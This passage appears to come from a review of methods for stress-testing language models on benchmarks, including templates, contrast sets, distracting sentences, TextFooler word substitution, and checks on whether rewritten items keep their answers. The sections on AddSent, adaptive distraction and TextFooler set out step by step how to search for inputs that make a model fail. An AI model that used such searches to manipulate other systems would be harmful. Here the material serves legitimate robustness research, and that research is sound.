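1. List the abilities that the task requires, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and who did what to whom.
2. For each ability, write up to three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple items with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping one city for another. A directional test makes a change that should push the answer a known way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make its tone more positive.
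3. Write each test as a template with slots, such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", and list words for each slot. One of the resulting items is "I didn't love the food". A language model can suggest words for the lists.
4. Run the model on the resulting items and calculate its failure rate, the share of items on which its output breaks the expectation.

Invariance and directional tests don't need stated answers, so they can use any text from the right domain. But a model that gives the same answer to everything passes every invariance test, which is a good reason to run minimum functionality tests as well.

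Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. They tested commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019, along with two research models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa. One template produced items like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should count as positive or neutral. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems failed every one of these items, Google's failed 90.4%, BERT 84.8% and RoBERTa 7.2%. Yet BERT was right on 91.5% of the items containing a negation in its own benchmark, a set of film reviews. Most of those reviews presumably contain enough other clues for a model to judge the tone without working out what the negation does.

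A high failure rate can also come from a mismatch between the test and the model. BERT and RoBERTa failed on more than 80% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but their training data had only positive and negative labels.

Templates make it easy to change one thing at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model trained on SQuAD passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time, but when the roles were swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. Trouble with negation would have affected both versions, so a stereotype about doctors must explain most of the difference. The pattern reversed when "secretary" replaced "doctor".

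The method takes little time. In a session of about five hours, Microsoft's sentiment team thought of roughly 30 tests, implemented about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs in a product they had already tested heavily. In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours each testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those with the list of abilities and the template tools wrote an average of 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. Those without either wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 such bugs.

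Because the items are so simple, difficulty is rarely a good explanation for a model's failures on them. But the failure rate depends on which templates and words the testers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in use.

### Minimal edits by experts

Sentences from one template are all alike, and few resemble the benchmark's own items. Editing real test items keeps their variety. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that a benchmark's creators make these edits themselves. The creators first list the phenomena the benchmark is meant to test and draw a sample of test items. They then make one or more small edits to each item, usually to change the correct answer, and record which phenomenon each edit targets. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The creators should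 not look at any model's answers while editing, because that would bias the items towards that model's weaknesses.

MATRES, a benchmark on the order of events, includes the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events but leaves nearly everything else in place, including any words that might give away the answer.

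Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested a strong model of the time on each. These are five of the results.

| Benchmark | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| IMDb | Tone of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
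| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Universal Dependencies (English) | Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. It can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. Suppose that each item has two possible answers, and each set contains an original and one edit that changes the correct answer. A model that ignores the edit gives the same answer twice, so it gets exactly one item right in every set, for 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. A model that guesses at random also has 50% accuracy on average, but its consistency is 25%.

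Universal Dependencies is a collection of sentences with their grammar marked. In one of them, "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the rewritten version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Such sentences offer only two sensible choices, so random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time. The model's consistency was 17.3%, so it must often have made the same choice for both versions, regardless of what the phrase meant.

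Consistency scores can't be compared between benchmarks, because larger sets are harder to get entirely right. The IMDb sets have two items each, while the BoolQ sets average almost six. If the model's errors on BoolQ were independent and all the sets were the same size, its consistency would be about 17%. Its actual consistency is 59%, so the errors must cluster, meaning the model gets some sets entirely right and makes several mistakes in others.

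The edited items could simply be harder than the originals. To check this, members of the team answered at least 100 original items and their edited counterparts from each of four benchmarks, avoiding items they had written. Their scores fell by three points or less on three benchmarks. On the fourth, Quoref, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1, so added difficulty may explain a good part of the model's drop.

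Most edits took one to three minutes each, so a thousand items would take 17 to 50 hours. Grammatical edits took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues say that a model that fails a contrast set gets the task wrong near that item, but a model that passes may still lack the ability, because no editor can cover every nearby wording.

### Counterfactual edits by online workers

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to make similar edits to SNLI pairs and film reviews. The workers had to make a given new answer correct, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. For each SNLI pair, they rewrote only the premise to fit each of the two other answers, then rewrote only the hypothesis to fit each of them.

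One premise describes an elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair, and its hypothesis is "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". A worker changed "woman" in the premise to "person", which changed the label from entailment to neutral.

Three other workers checked each edited pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Editing a sentence took about four minutes and cost $0.65, and each check cost $0.15. The whole study, including the film reviews, cost $10,778.14.

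BERT, trained on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with an edited hypothesis and only 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 69.0%, 53.2% and 15.4% on the same three sets, which helps to explain the gap between BERT's last two scores. The classifier still did far better than chance on the edited hypotheses, so the workers who rewrote them must have added new words that can be used to predict the label, which was impossible for workers who edited only the premise.

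The 15.4% follows almost exactly from the design. Each edit to the premise makes the old answer wrong, but the classifier sees only the hypothesis, which stays the same, so it repeats its old answer. It therefore gets both edited versions wrong for the 69% of original pairs it got right. For the other 31%, its answer is correct for one of the two edited versions, so it should score half of 31%, or 15.5%.

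BERT scored 54.3%, well above that, so it was using the premise to some extent. Its 36-point drop is still strong evidence that its original score relied on something other than the relation between the two sentences. Editing the premise is the better test for NLI benchmarks whose hypotheses contain give-away words.

### An added distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the question and answer alone and added a sentence to the passage. Their method, AddSent, writes a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the SQuAD question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works like this:

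1. Change the question's meaning by replacing adjectives and nouns with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Take a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution".
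4. Have five online workers correct the sentence independently, and three more remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer.
5. Add each remaining version to the end of the passage in turn, run the model on all of them, and keep the one that produces its worst answer.

They measured performance with F1, which gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the correct answer. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The smallest drop was about 27 points, for a simple baseline that had originally scored only 50.4, and the largest was 46.

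When the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. This suggests that the models selected text that shared words with the question and had the right type of answer nearby, even if it was about something else.

Training on such sentences raised the score of one model, BiDAF, but the score fell when Jia and Liang changed the sentences. BiDAF scored 34.8 on AddSent with ordinary training and 70.4 after training on passages with added sentences. When Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence to the start of the passage and used a new list of fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the old fake answers.

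### Distractions guided by the model's answers

Language models can now write the distraction and adapt it to the model under test. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, report that this approach lowered performance by more than 45% on average across four benchmarks. An earlier version of the work, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, sets out the procedure for multiple-choice questions:

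1. A classifier trained on the results of earlier searches discards questions that are unlikely to break.
2. A second language model sees the question, the correct answer and the wrong options. For each wrong option, it writes some extra context meant to draw the tested model towards that option.
3. An automatic check discards versions that change the question's meaning or make it too long.
4. The tested model answers each remaining version several times. If it is never right, the version goes into the stress set.
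5. The other versions join a queue. The program takes the most promising one, adds more context and repeats the process.

For the MMLU question about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, text added to promote the wrong option, 75, might mention a teacher who subtracted 25 from 100 to find how far apart the ends of the list are (an invented example). The statement is true and irrelevant, but the subtraction gives 75.

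The queue ranks versions by this value:

*V* = *e*^(2/*r*) / *d*

Here *r* is the share of the model's attempts that were correct, and *d* is the version's depth in the search, which grows as the program adds context. A version at depth 1 that the model gets right half the time has a value of about 55, while one that it always gets right has a value of about 7. The search therefore concentrates on questions that the model already answers inconsistently, and dividing by *d* makes the search less likely to keep adding context indefinitely.

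Huang and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on MMLU and three other benchmarks. The first step of the procedure selects questions that are easy to disrupt, so the drop in scores would probably be smaller over the whole of MMLU.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models had the necessary knowledge, since they could answer the same questions without the distraction. They found that better prompts helped only a little, while further training helped much more. Given what happened to BiDAF, the retrained models would be worth testing on distractions of a different form.

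### Searching for words that change the answer

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. One of its SNLI examples has the premise "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the hypothesis "The child is at the beach". People use beach balls in many places, so the correct answer is neutral. The search goes through these steps:

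1. Delete each word of the hypothesis in turn and measure how much the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. Rank the words by this effect, with extra weight for any word whose deletion changes the answer outright.
2. Remove common function words from the ranking. This leaves only "child" and "beach".
3. For the highest-ranked word, find up to 50 words with similar numerical representations, which a language system learns from how people use words. "Youngster" is a candidate for "child", and "shore" for "beach".
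4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if an automatic measure finds the new sentence too different from the original.
6. Run the model on the versions that are left. If any of them changes its answer, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the model's confidence the most and return to step 3 with the next word.

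The search ended with "The youngster is at the shore". The search stops as soon as BERT's answer changes, so one replacement must not have been enough.

On 1,000 SNLI items, this procedure reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing an average of 18.5% of the words. On MNLI items from genres included in the training data, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6%. An SNLI item took about 60 queries to the model, and a long film review took more than 1,100. The method requires a model that outputs its confidence as well as its answer.

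Some of the replacements change the correct answer. In a sample of 100 SNLI items, people's labels for the original and rewritten versions agreed 85% of the time. Even if BERT was right in every case where the labels differed, its accuracy would be only about 19%, so items with changed answers cannot account for most of the drop.

When TextFooler succeeds, it shows that at least one similar wording of an item changes the model's answer, but not that anyone is likely to use that wording. Few people would write "The boys are in band garment", another of its successful rewrites.

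### People writing items against a model

People can also do the searching, and they are not limited to swapping words. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI benchmark this way, in three rounds. In each round:

1. A worker receives a short passage and one of the three NLI answers, and writes a hypothesis for which that answer is correct.
2. The current model answers the new pair, and the worker sees how confident it is in each option. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
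3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the pair, with a third to break ties.
4. Confirmed failures supply the round's development and test sets. Most of the round's other items go into the training set, and a stronger model trained on them becomes the opponent in the next round.

In one passage from the third round, a goose ran onto a rugby field, and the crowd chanted its name as the players escorted it off. The worker wrote the hypothesis "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field". This follows from the passage, but the model answered neutral.

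The first round used BERT, and the later ones used groups of RoBERTa models so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The third round added news, fiction, speech and instructions to the earlier Wikipedia passages. Excluding checking, each confirmed item took an average of 3.3 minutes to write in the first round, 5.9 in the second and 4.7 in the third.

The checks were necessary to catch doubtful items. In the first round, the model disagreed with the worker's intended answer on 29.7% of attempts, but the checkers confirmed real mistakes on only 18.3%. In the second round, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so about half of the model's apparent failures in that round were doubtful.

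These are the test scores of models trained on all three rounds together with SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, given only the hypothesis | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Random guessing would score 33%. In ANLI's second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher with the passage than without it. These scores are from 2019 and 2020 and don't measure current models. ANLI is still in use, though, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared MNLI with it as the harder benchmark in their 2026 noun-deletion test.

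A low ANLI score can mislead if the model was used to select the items. BERT scored 0% on the first round's test set before training on any ANLI data because the set contains only items it had got wrong. The share of attempts that fooled the model is more informative. It fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, even though workers had more tries per passage, which suggests that the second round's model was harder to fool. Whether such items are fair to rival models is a separate problem that affects rankings.

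### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can make changes that are hard to write as rules, such as turning a formal sentence into a casual one. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of change, from typing errors to Singaporean English. For each kind, GPT-4o received an instruction to make one small change to an existing test item. Four people then checked that each result was coherent and contained the intended change. People also reclassified the modified items in case the correct answer had changed.

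The kinds of rewrite have subtypes, which help diagnose a model's specific weaknesses. For example, negation can change "afraid" in "They were afraid of the robots" to "not afraid", "seldom afraid", "fearless" or "not unafraid", and a model may handle some of these but not others.

People accepted more than 70% of GPT-4o's rewrites for 10 of the 14 kinds of change, but only 50% to 63% for the other four, which included swapping grammatical roles and changing the words that link clauses. The final sets had around 100 items for each kind of change and task.

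Otmakhova and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2, T5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They reported the change in score in an unusual way. If *A* is the score on the original items and *B* the score on the rewritten ones, the weighted change is:

(*B* − *A*) × log *A* / log 100

The weighted figures are close to percentage points, but a fall from a high score counts slightly more than an equal fall from a lower one. A fall from 90% to 80% becomes −9.8, and one from 50% to 40% becomes −8.5.

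The clearest result was for negation in a task where the model judges whether the last line of a dialogue contradicts the earlier lines. All six models did worse, with weighted changes between −18.5 (GPT-4o) and −29.6 (Llama 3.1). In named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and so on), negation had little effect, but changing capital letters led to weighted changes of −10.7 to −16.9 for the three older models and −6.4 for Llama 3.1. A tester who tried only the best-known changes could easily miss the one that matters for a given task.

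Many of the smaller differences are probably noise. With 100 items, a change of five points is a net change of only five answers. The three tasks reported in most detail involve 306 comparisons in total, so about 15 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance.

The experiment also gives a reason not to test a model on its own rewrites. GPT-4o's score in named entity recognition rose after several kinds of change, while the other models showed no such pattern. Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that names were easier for GPT-4o to pick out once it had rewritten the text around them.

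In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) chose kinds of rewrite that resemble the way different people write: changes of preposition, synonyms, switches between active and passive, formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced up to five versions of each text, and automatic filters selected the first acceptable one. Among the versions that passed the filters, people had approved 93% of those in formal style but only 43% of those that switched between active and passive.

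If no version passed, the item kept its original wording. This is a sensible way to keep the test set complete, but it makes the measured drop smaller, because a model cannot lose points on an unchanged item. Anyone reporting the drop should also say how many items were actually rewritten.

### Average case and worst case

Methods that search for failures measure worst-case accuracy, while those that don't measure average-case accuracy. For an item with many valid rewrites, average-case accuracy is the share that the model gets right, weighted by how often each rewrite would come up in ordinary use. Under worst-case accuracy, the model gets credit for the item only if it gets every rewrite right.

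In an average-case test, researchers choose rewrites without looking at the model's answers. The drop in score can then estimate how much the model's performance would fall in ordinary use, if the rewrites resemble what people write. Chataigner and colleagues aimed for this, but they had little access to real users' messages, so they based their choices on linguistic research. CheckList and contrast sets don't use the model's answers either, but people chose their items to probe particular abilities, so the scores measure those abilities, not everyday performance.

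A worst-case search gives a lower bound on the drop in accuracy. Each failure it finds is real, as long as the stated answer still holds, but a better search might find more. For example, the search in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) left models with accuracy 15% lower on average than TextFooler did, while changing fewer words, so TextFooler had missed some of the same models' failures.

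Jia and Liang measured both the worst-case and the average drop with the same distracting sentences. AddSent, which keeps the most damaging version, lowered the average F1 of the sixteen models by 39 points. AddOneSent, which adds one approved version at random, lowered it by about 29. Even the smaller figure is an average only over AddSent's own sentences, and real passages seldom end with sentences like these.

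People's scores fell by 13.1 points on AddSent and 3.4 on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang attribute most of the difference to ordinary mistakes. If several groups answer the same question and only the worst answer counts, a careless mistake by any one of them counts as a failure. Worst-case scoring affects the human baseline in the same way as the model's score, so AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison with people.

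Jin and colleagues found a larger gap between random and targeted word replacement. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 59.2% when they replaced words chosen at random and to 4.0% when they replaced the most influential words. Even with random words, they searched for the most damaging replacement for each one, so the 59.2% is not purely an average-case result.

Accuracy drops on random rewrites and drops found by searching for failures are not comparable, because more searching produces a larger drop for the same model. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of failing any given rewrite of an item, independently of the others. With one random rewrite per item, it fails 10% of the items. If a search tries five rewrites per item and counts the item as failed when the model fails any of them, it fails 41%. With 50 rewrites, it fails 99.5%. Real failures are not independent, so the true figures would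 rise more slowly.

So the drop of more than 45% from adaptive distraction and the changes of a few points for most of FLUKE's rewrites don't show that irrelevant context is a bigger weakness than casual style or typing errors. AddSent's 39-point drop also can't be compared with the 2025 result to judge whether models have become more or less distractible. Two worst-case drops are comparable only if the searches used the same method, number of attempts and kind of starting items.

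The choice of method therefore depends on the question.

| Question | Suitable method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a basic ability, such as handling negation? | Templates, as in CheckList | A few hours for a first set of tests |
| Does it notice small changes that alter the answer? | Contrast sets, scored by consistency | 1–3 minutes of expert time per item for most tasks |
| Does it use the premise, or mainly cues in the hypothesis? | Counterfactual edits to the premise | $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check in 2019 |
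| Can irrelevant text mislead it? | One random distracting sentence per item, as in AddOneSent | Several workers to correct and check each sentence |
| How much does performance fall when people phrase things differently? | Language-model rewrites modelled on real users | Human checks, especially for changes of sentence structure |
| Does any nearby wording or added context make it fail? | A search such as TextFooler or adaptive distraction | Dozens to thousands of queries per item |
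| What can inventive people find that automatic rules miss? | Writing against the model in rounds, as in ANLI | 3–6 minutes of writing per confirmed item, plus checking |

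## Checking that the stated answer still holds

Most ways of rewriting test items sometimes make the stated answer wrong, as when "pitch" replaces "field" in the premise about the dogs. A model that interprets the new sentence correctly and answers "neutral" then loses the point, and gets the same score as a model that misinterprets the synonym.

### The size of the false drop

Suppose that a model is fully robust, so rewording changes its answer only when the correct answer changes. Let *a* be its score on valid items, *v* the share of rewrites for which the stated answer no longer holds, and *a*′ its score on those. Its score on the whole stress set is (1 − *v*)*a* + *va*′, so its drop is:

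*a* − [(1 − *v*)*a* + *va*′] = *v*(*a* − *a*′)

The model has no weakness here, so the entire drop is spurious. With *v* = 5%, *a* = 90% and *a*′ = 15%, the drop is 3.75 points, as large as many published effects of rewording.

The value of *a*′ depends on how the rewrite broke the question. If the rewrite makes a different option correct, a good model will choose that option and score close to zero. If it makes a four-option question unanswerable, the model can only guess, scoring about 25%. In both cases a strong model's score drops more than a weak one's, because the strong model answered more of the original questions correctly. Bad rewrites can therefore make better models look more fragile.

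Real models are not fully robust, so an observed drop *D* usually mixes real and false failures. If someone has estimated *v* and *a*′ by checking a sample, the drop on the valid items alone is:

(*D* − *v*(*a* − *a*′)) / (1 − *v*)

With the figures above, an observed drop of 6 points shrinks to about 2.4.

Bad rewrites are also much more common among a model's errors than in the stress set as a whole. In a set of 1,000 rewrites with the same figures, the robust model gets 95 of the 950 valid items wrong and about 43 of the 50 invalid ones, so 5% of the items produce 31% of the errors. It is therefore worth reading the failures first, as *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) did when it reviewed the 60 items per benchmark whose scores had changed most, but estimating *v* still requires a random sample.

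Searches such as TextFooler make the problem worse, because every success against a fully robust model would be a bad rewrite.

### What people found in automatically generated items

Researchers call such a search an adversarial attack. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an attack's changes had preserved a review's meaning. They wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28. In one of them, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT labeled the original review positive and the rewrite negative, and the second label is arguably correct.

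Earlier researchers often asked people how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues think this question gives overly favorable results, because two sentences that differ in only a few words look similar even when their meanings differ.

They then used people's judgements to set stricter limits on TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to about 4. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from between 85% and 95%, depending on the dataset, to between 5% and 15%. On SNLI it fell from 94.5% to 7.2%.

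Limits this strict also reject good synonyms, so the search lost some valid rewrites along with the bad ones, and fewer than nine in ten of the original successes may have been invalid. The word limit mattered most. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the others, success on SNLI rose back to 69.8%. They collected ratings only for reviews, so nobody checked whether the limits suit SNLI's captions.

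A rewrite can also damage a text's meaning while the stated answer still holds. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people label reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews were original, and others had been rewritten by one of nine attacks. People gave the stated answer for 88.8% of the originals and 85.9% of TextFooler's rewrites, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they rated how well TextFooler preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. A garbled complaint about a restaurant is usually still recognisable as a complaint, so its label still holds and it doesn't contribute to the false drop.

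Other attacks did much worse. For BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to suggest replacement words, people gave the stated answer only 55.4% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The average over all nine attacks was 71.9%.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known figure on this subject. It introduced AdvGLUE, a stress set made by applying 14 kinds of attack and hand-made test to GLUE tasks, and reports that around 90% of the automatically generated items changed the meaning or misled human annotators. But most of the discarded items never reached a human. One automatic filter removed items that failed to fool all three of the models used to build the set, which has nothing to do with whether the stated answer holds. Another removed items in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words.

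For attacks on individual words in MNLI, these two filters removed about 81% of the items. Five people then labelled each remaining item, which stayed in the set if at least four of them gave the original answer. They rejected about 71% of these items, and between 53% and 70% in the other four tasks. The rejection rate also varied greatly by type of attack. On MNLI, people rejected about 78% of the TextFooler items that reached them, but only 35% of those from TextBugger, which mostly adds typing errors.

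Even 71% needs a comparison, because some unaltered items would also fail this test. Wang and colleagues found that their annotators averaged 80.4% on unaltered MNLI items. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, fewer than four out of five would give the stated answer for about a quarter of these items, and the rule would reject them. The attacks still made failure far more common.

The items that remained were hard for 2021 models. DeBERTa, for example, averaged 92.7 on GLUE but 60.9 on AdvGLUE. After this much checking, bad rewrites can't explain most of that gap, though it is large partly because the items were chosen for having fooled three other models.

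### Synonyms, syntax and the "ladder of necessities"

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, asked whether language models are more sensitive to changes of wording or of sentence structure. They tested 23 models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families on MMLU, 1,000 SQuAD questions and AMEGA, a set of 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases. They made two new versions of each benchmark:

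- **Synonyms:** Llama 3.3 70B replaced words throughout each item, with instructions to preserve the meaning and keep technical terms. In SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer intact in the passage.
- **Syntax:** A grammar program identified the subject, object and other parts of each main clause. Rules then determined which of eight changes were possible, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and Llama carried out one of them.

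These are the average drops over all 23 models.

| Benchmark | Synonyms | Syntax |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, in points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (F1, in points) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammar. When words in MMLU questions were replaced with synonyms, the drop in scores was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance for those models. Bad rewrites could still explain it, because every model answered the same rewritten questions.

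Their own example gives reason to doubt that the stated answer still holds after synonyms are substituted. The original MMLU question says that Abraham Maslow thought some motives more imperative to survival than others, and asks which approach expresses this. The stated answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. In the synonym version, the answer becomes "Ladder of necessities", and the other options are "Equilibrium regulation", "Objective-establishing" and "Anticipation-benefit". The syntax version rearranges the question but keeps all four original options.

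A careful reader could still choose the ladder, because a ladder has higher and lower rungs, so the stated answer arguably still holds. But the question now tests whether the reader can work out which odd phrase is a disguised version of the theory's name, whereas remembering the name was enough to answer the original. Knowing that name is part of the knowledge MMLU is meant to test, so missing the new item doesn't show that a model was using a shortcut. The rewrite also violates the instruction to keep technical terms.

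Kostić and colleagues report no human validation of their rewrites, so the number of questions with this fault is unknown. The false-drop formula gives the share of bad rewrites needed to account for the whole 7.72-point drop. The 23 models averaged about 67% on the original questions, so the share would have to be 18% if a robust model could only guess on the bad items, or 11% to 12% if it always chose an option other than the stated answer. Items like the Maslow question, which many people would still get right, each lower the score less, so more of them would be needed. These shares are high, but people rejected a comparable or larger share of GPT-4o's rewrites for several kinds of change in FLUKE.

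The score drops for individual models also fit this explanation fairly well. The last column below shows how far a fully robust model's score would drop if 18% of the rewrites had become unanswerable.

| Model | Original MMLU score | Drop from synonyms | Predicted false drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 6.8 |
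| GPT-5-nano | 69.6% | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 | 11.0 |

Real fragility could also produce this pattern. If rewording made every model miss the same share of the questions it had answered correctly, the models with the highest original scores would again lose the most points. The table therefore can't show whether the drops come from faulty rewrites or fragile models. It does weaken another of the paper's conclusions, that larger models are less robust on MMLU. That conclusion rests on a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size and its drop, but the larger models had more points to lose. On SQuAD and AMEGA, they tended to lose less than the small ones.

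The comparison between synonyms and syntax has a similar weakness. On MMLU, the synonym version changed the answer options and the syntax version didn't, so the gap between the drops of 7.72 and 1.64 points may come from the options rather than from the difference between replacing words and restructuring sentences. On SQuAD, where the synonym version had to keep the answer in the passage unchanged, the two drops are only 0.66 points apart.

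Results from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also suggest that changes to the answer options contributed to the losses on the MMLU synonym version. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. Three AI experts rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. When the paraphrases changed mainly the vocabulary, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.8 points, compared with 9.3 on the synonym version. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.7 points, compared with a loss of 8.1 on the synonym version. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.1. The comparison is rough, because the *Brittlebench* figures are averages over six benchmarks and a different model did the rewriting. Romanou and colleagues also warn that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to answer than the originals, because the model tends to standardise the language.

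GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 4.8 points on paraphrases that people had approved, so some models seem to be sensitive to vocabulary. Models in general may depend on surface words, but the MMLU drop of 7.72 points is weak evidence for that. A better test would replace words in the questions but not in the answer options. Kostić and colleagues have published their rewritten items, so other researchers can check how many are bad.

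### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so a program can compare two texts by comparing their embeddings. This takes almost no computing time, but it mostly measures whether the texts are about the same subject, and one word can reverse an answer without changing the subject. Morris and colleagues give the example of comparing someone to a winter's day instead of a summer's day. TextFooler already used this kind of check, and people still doubted its rewrites. Raising the similarity threshold removes more bad items but also more good ones.

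A **two-way entailment** check uses an NLI model to test whether the original and the rewrite entail each other. This can catch added or missing information that a similarity score overlooks. However, the NLI model may rely on the same shortcuts that stress tests are meant to detect. Given its answers on HANS, BERT would have labeled "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" as entailing each other, so the check would have accepted one as a rewrite of the other.

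Unlike the first two checks, a **language-model judge** can assess whether the stated answer still holds. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge 2,400 items with typing errors, missing small words, or merged or split words, and it flagged only five as bad. On a smaller sample that experts also labelled, its judgements matched theirs 94% of the time. If GPT-5 flagged items just as rarely on that sample, most of the 6% disagreement must be items that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. With the values of *a* and *a*′ used earlier, if 6% of items were bad, they would create a false drop of 4.5 points.

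High agreement with people is a poor measure of a judge when most items are good. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested three judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, on 348 pairs of English sentences. One sentence in each pair is supposed to be grammatical and the other is not, and about 20 people had chosen between them. For 19 pairs, no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence. Given the same choice, the judges agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But a judge that approved every pair would also have scored about 95%. The three models caught 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, while a single person caught 47%.

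These percentages are uncertain because there are only 19 such pairs, and grammar pairs are not rewritten questions. Tang and Qu's second finding is firmer and more worrying. They added 1,693 pairs in Quebec French and tested ten small open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, GLM-4, Mistral, Yi-1.5, DeepSeek and Gemma 2 families. Among pairs whose label people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini's ratings flagged as bad than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. A model judge may therefore make a measured drop in accuracy too large by missing bad rewrites, or too small by throwing out difficult but valid ones.

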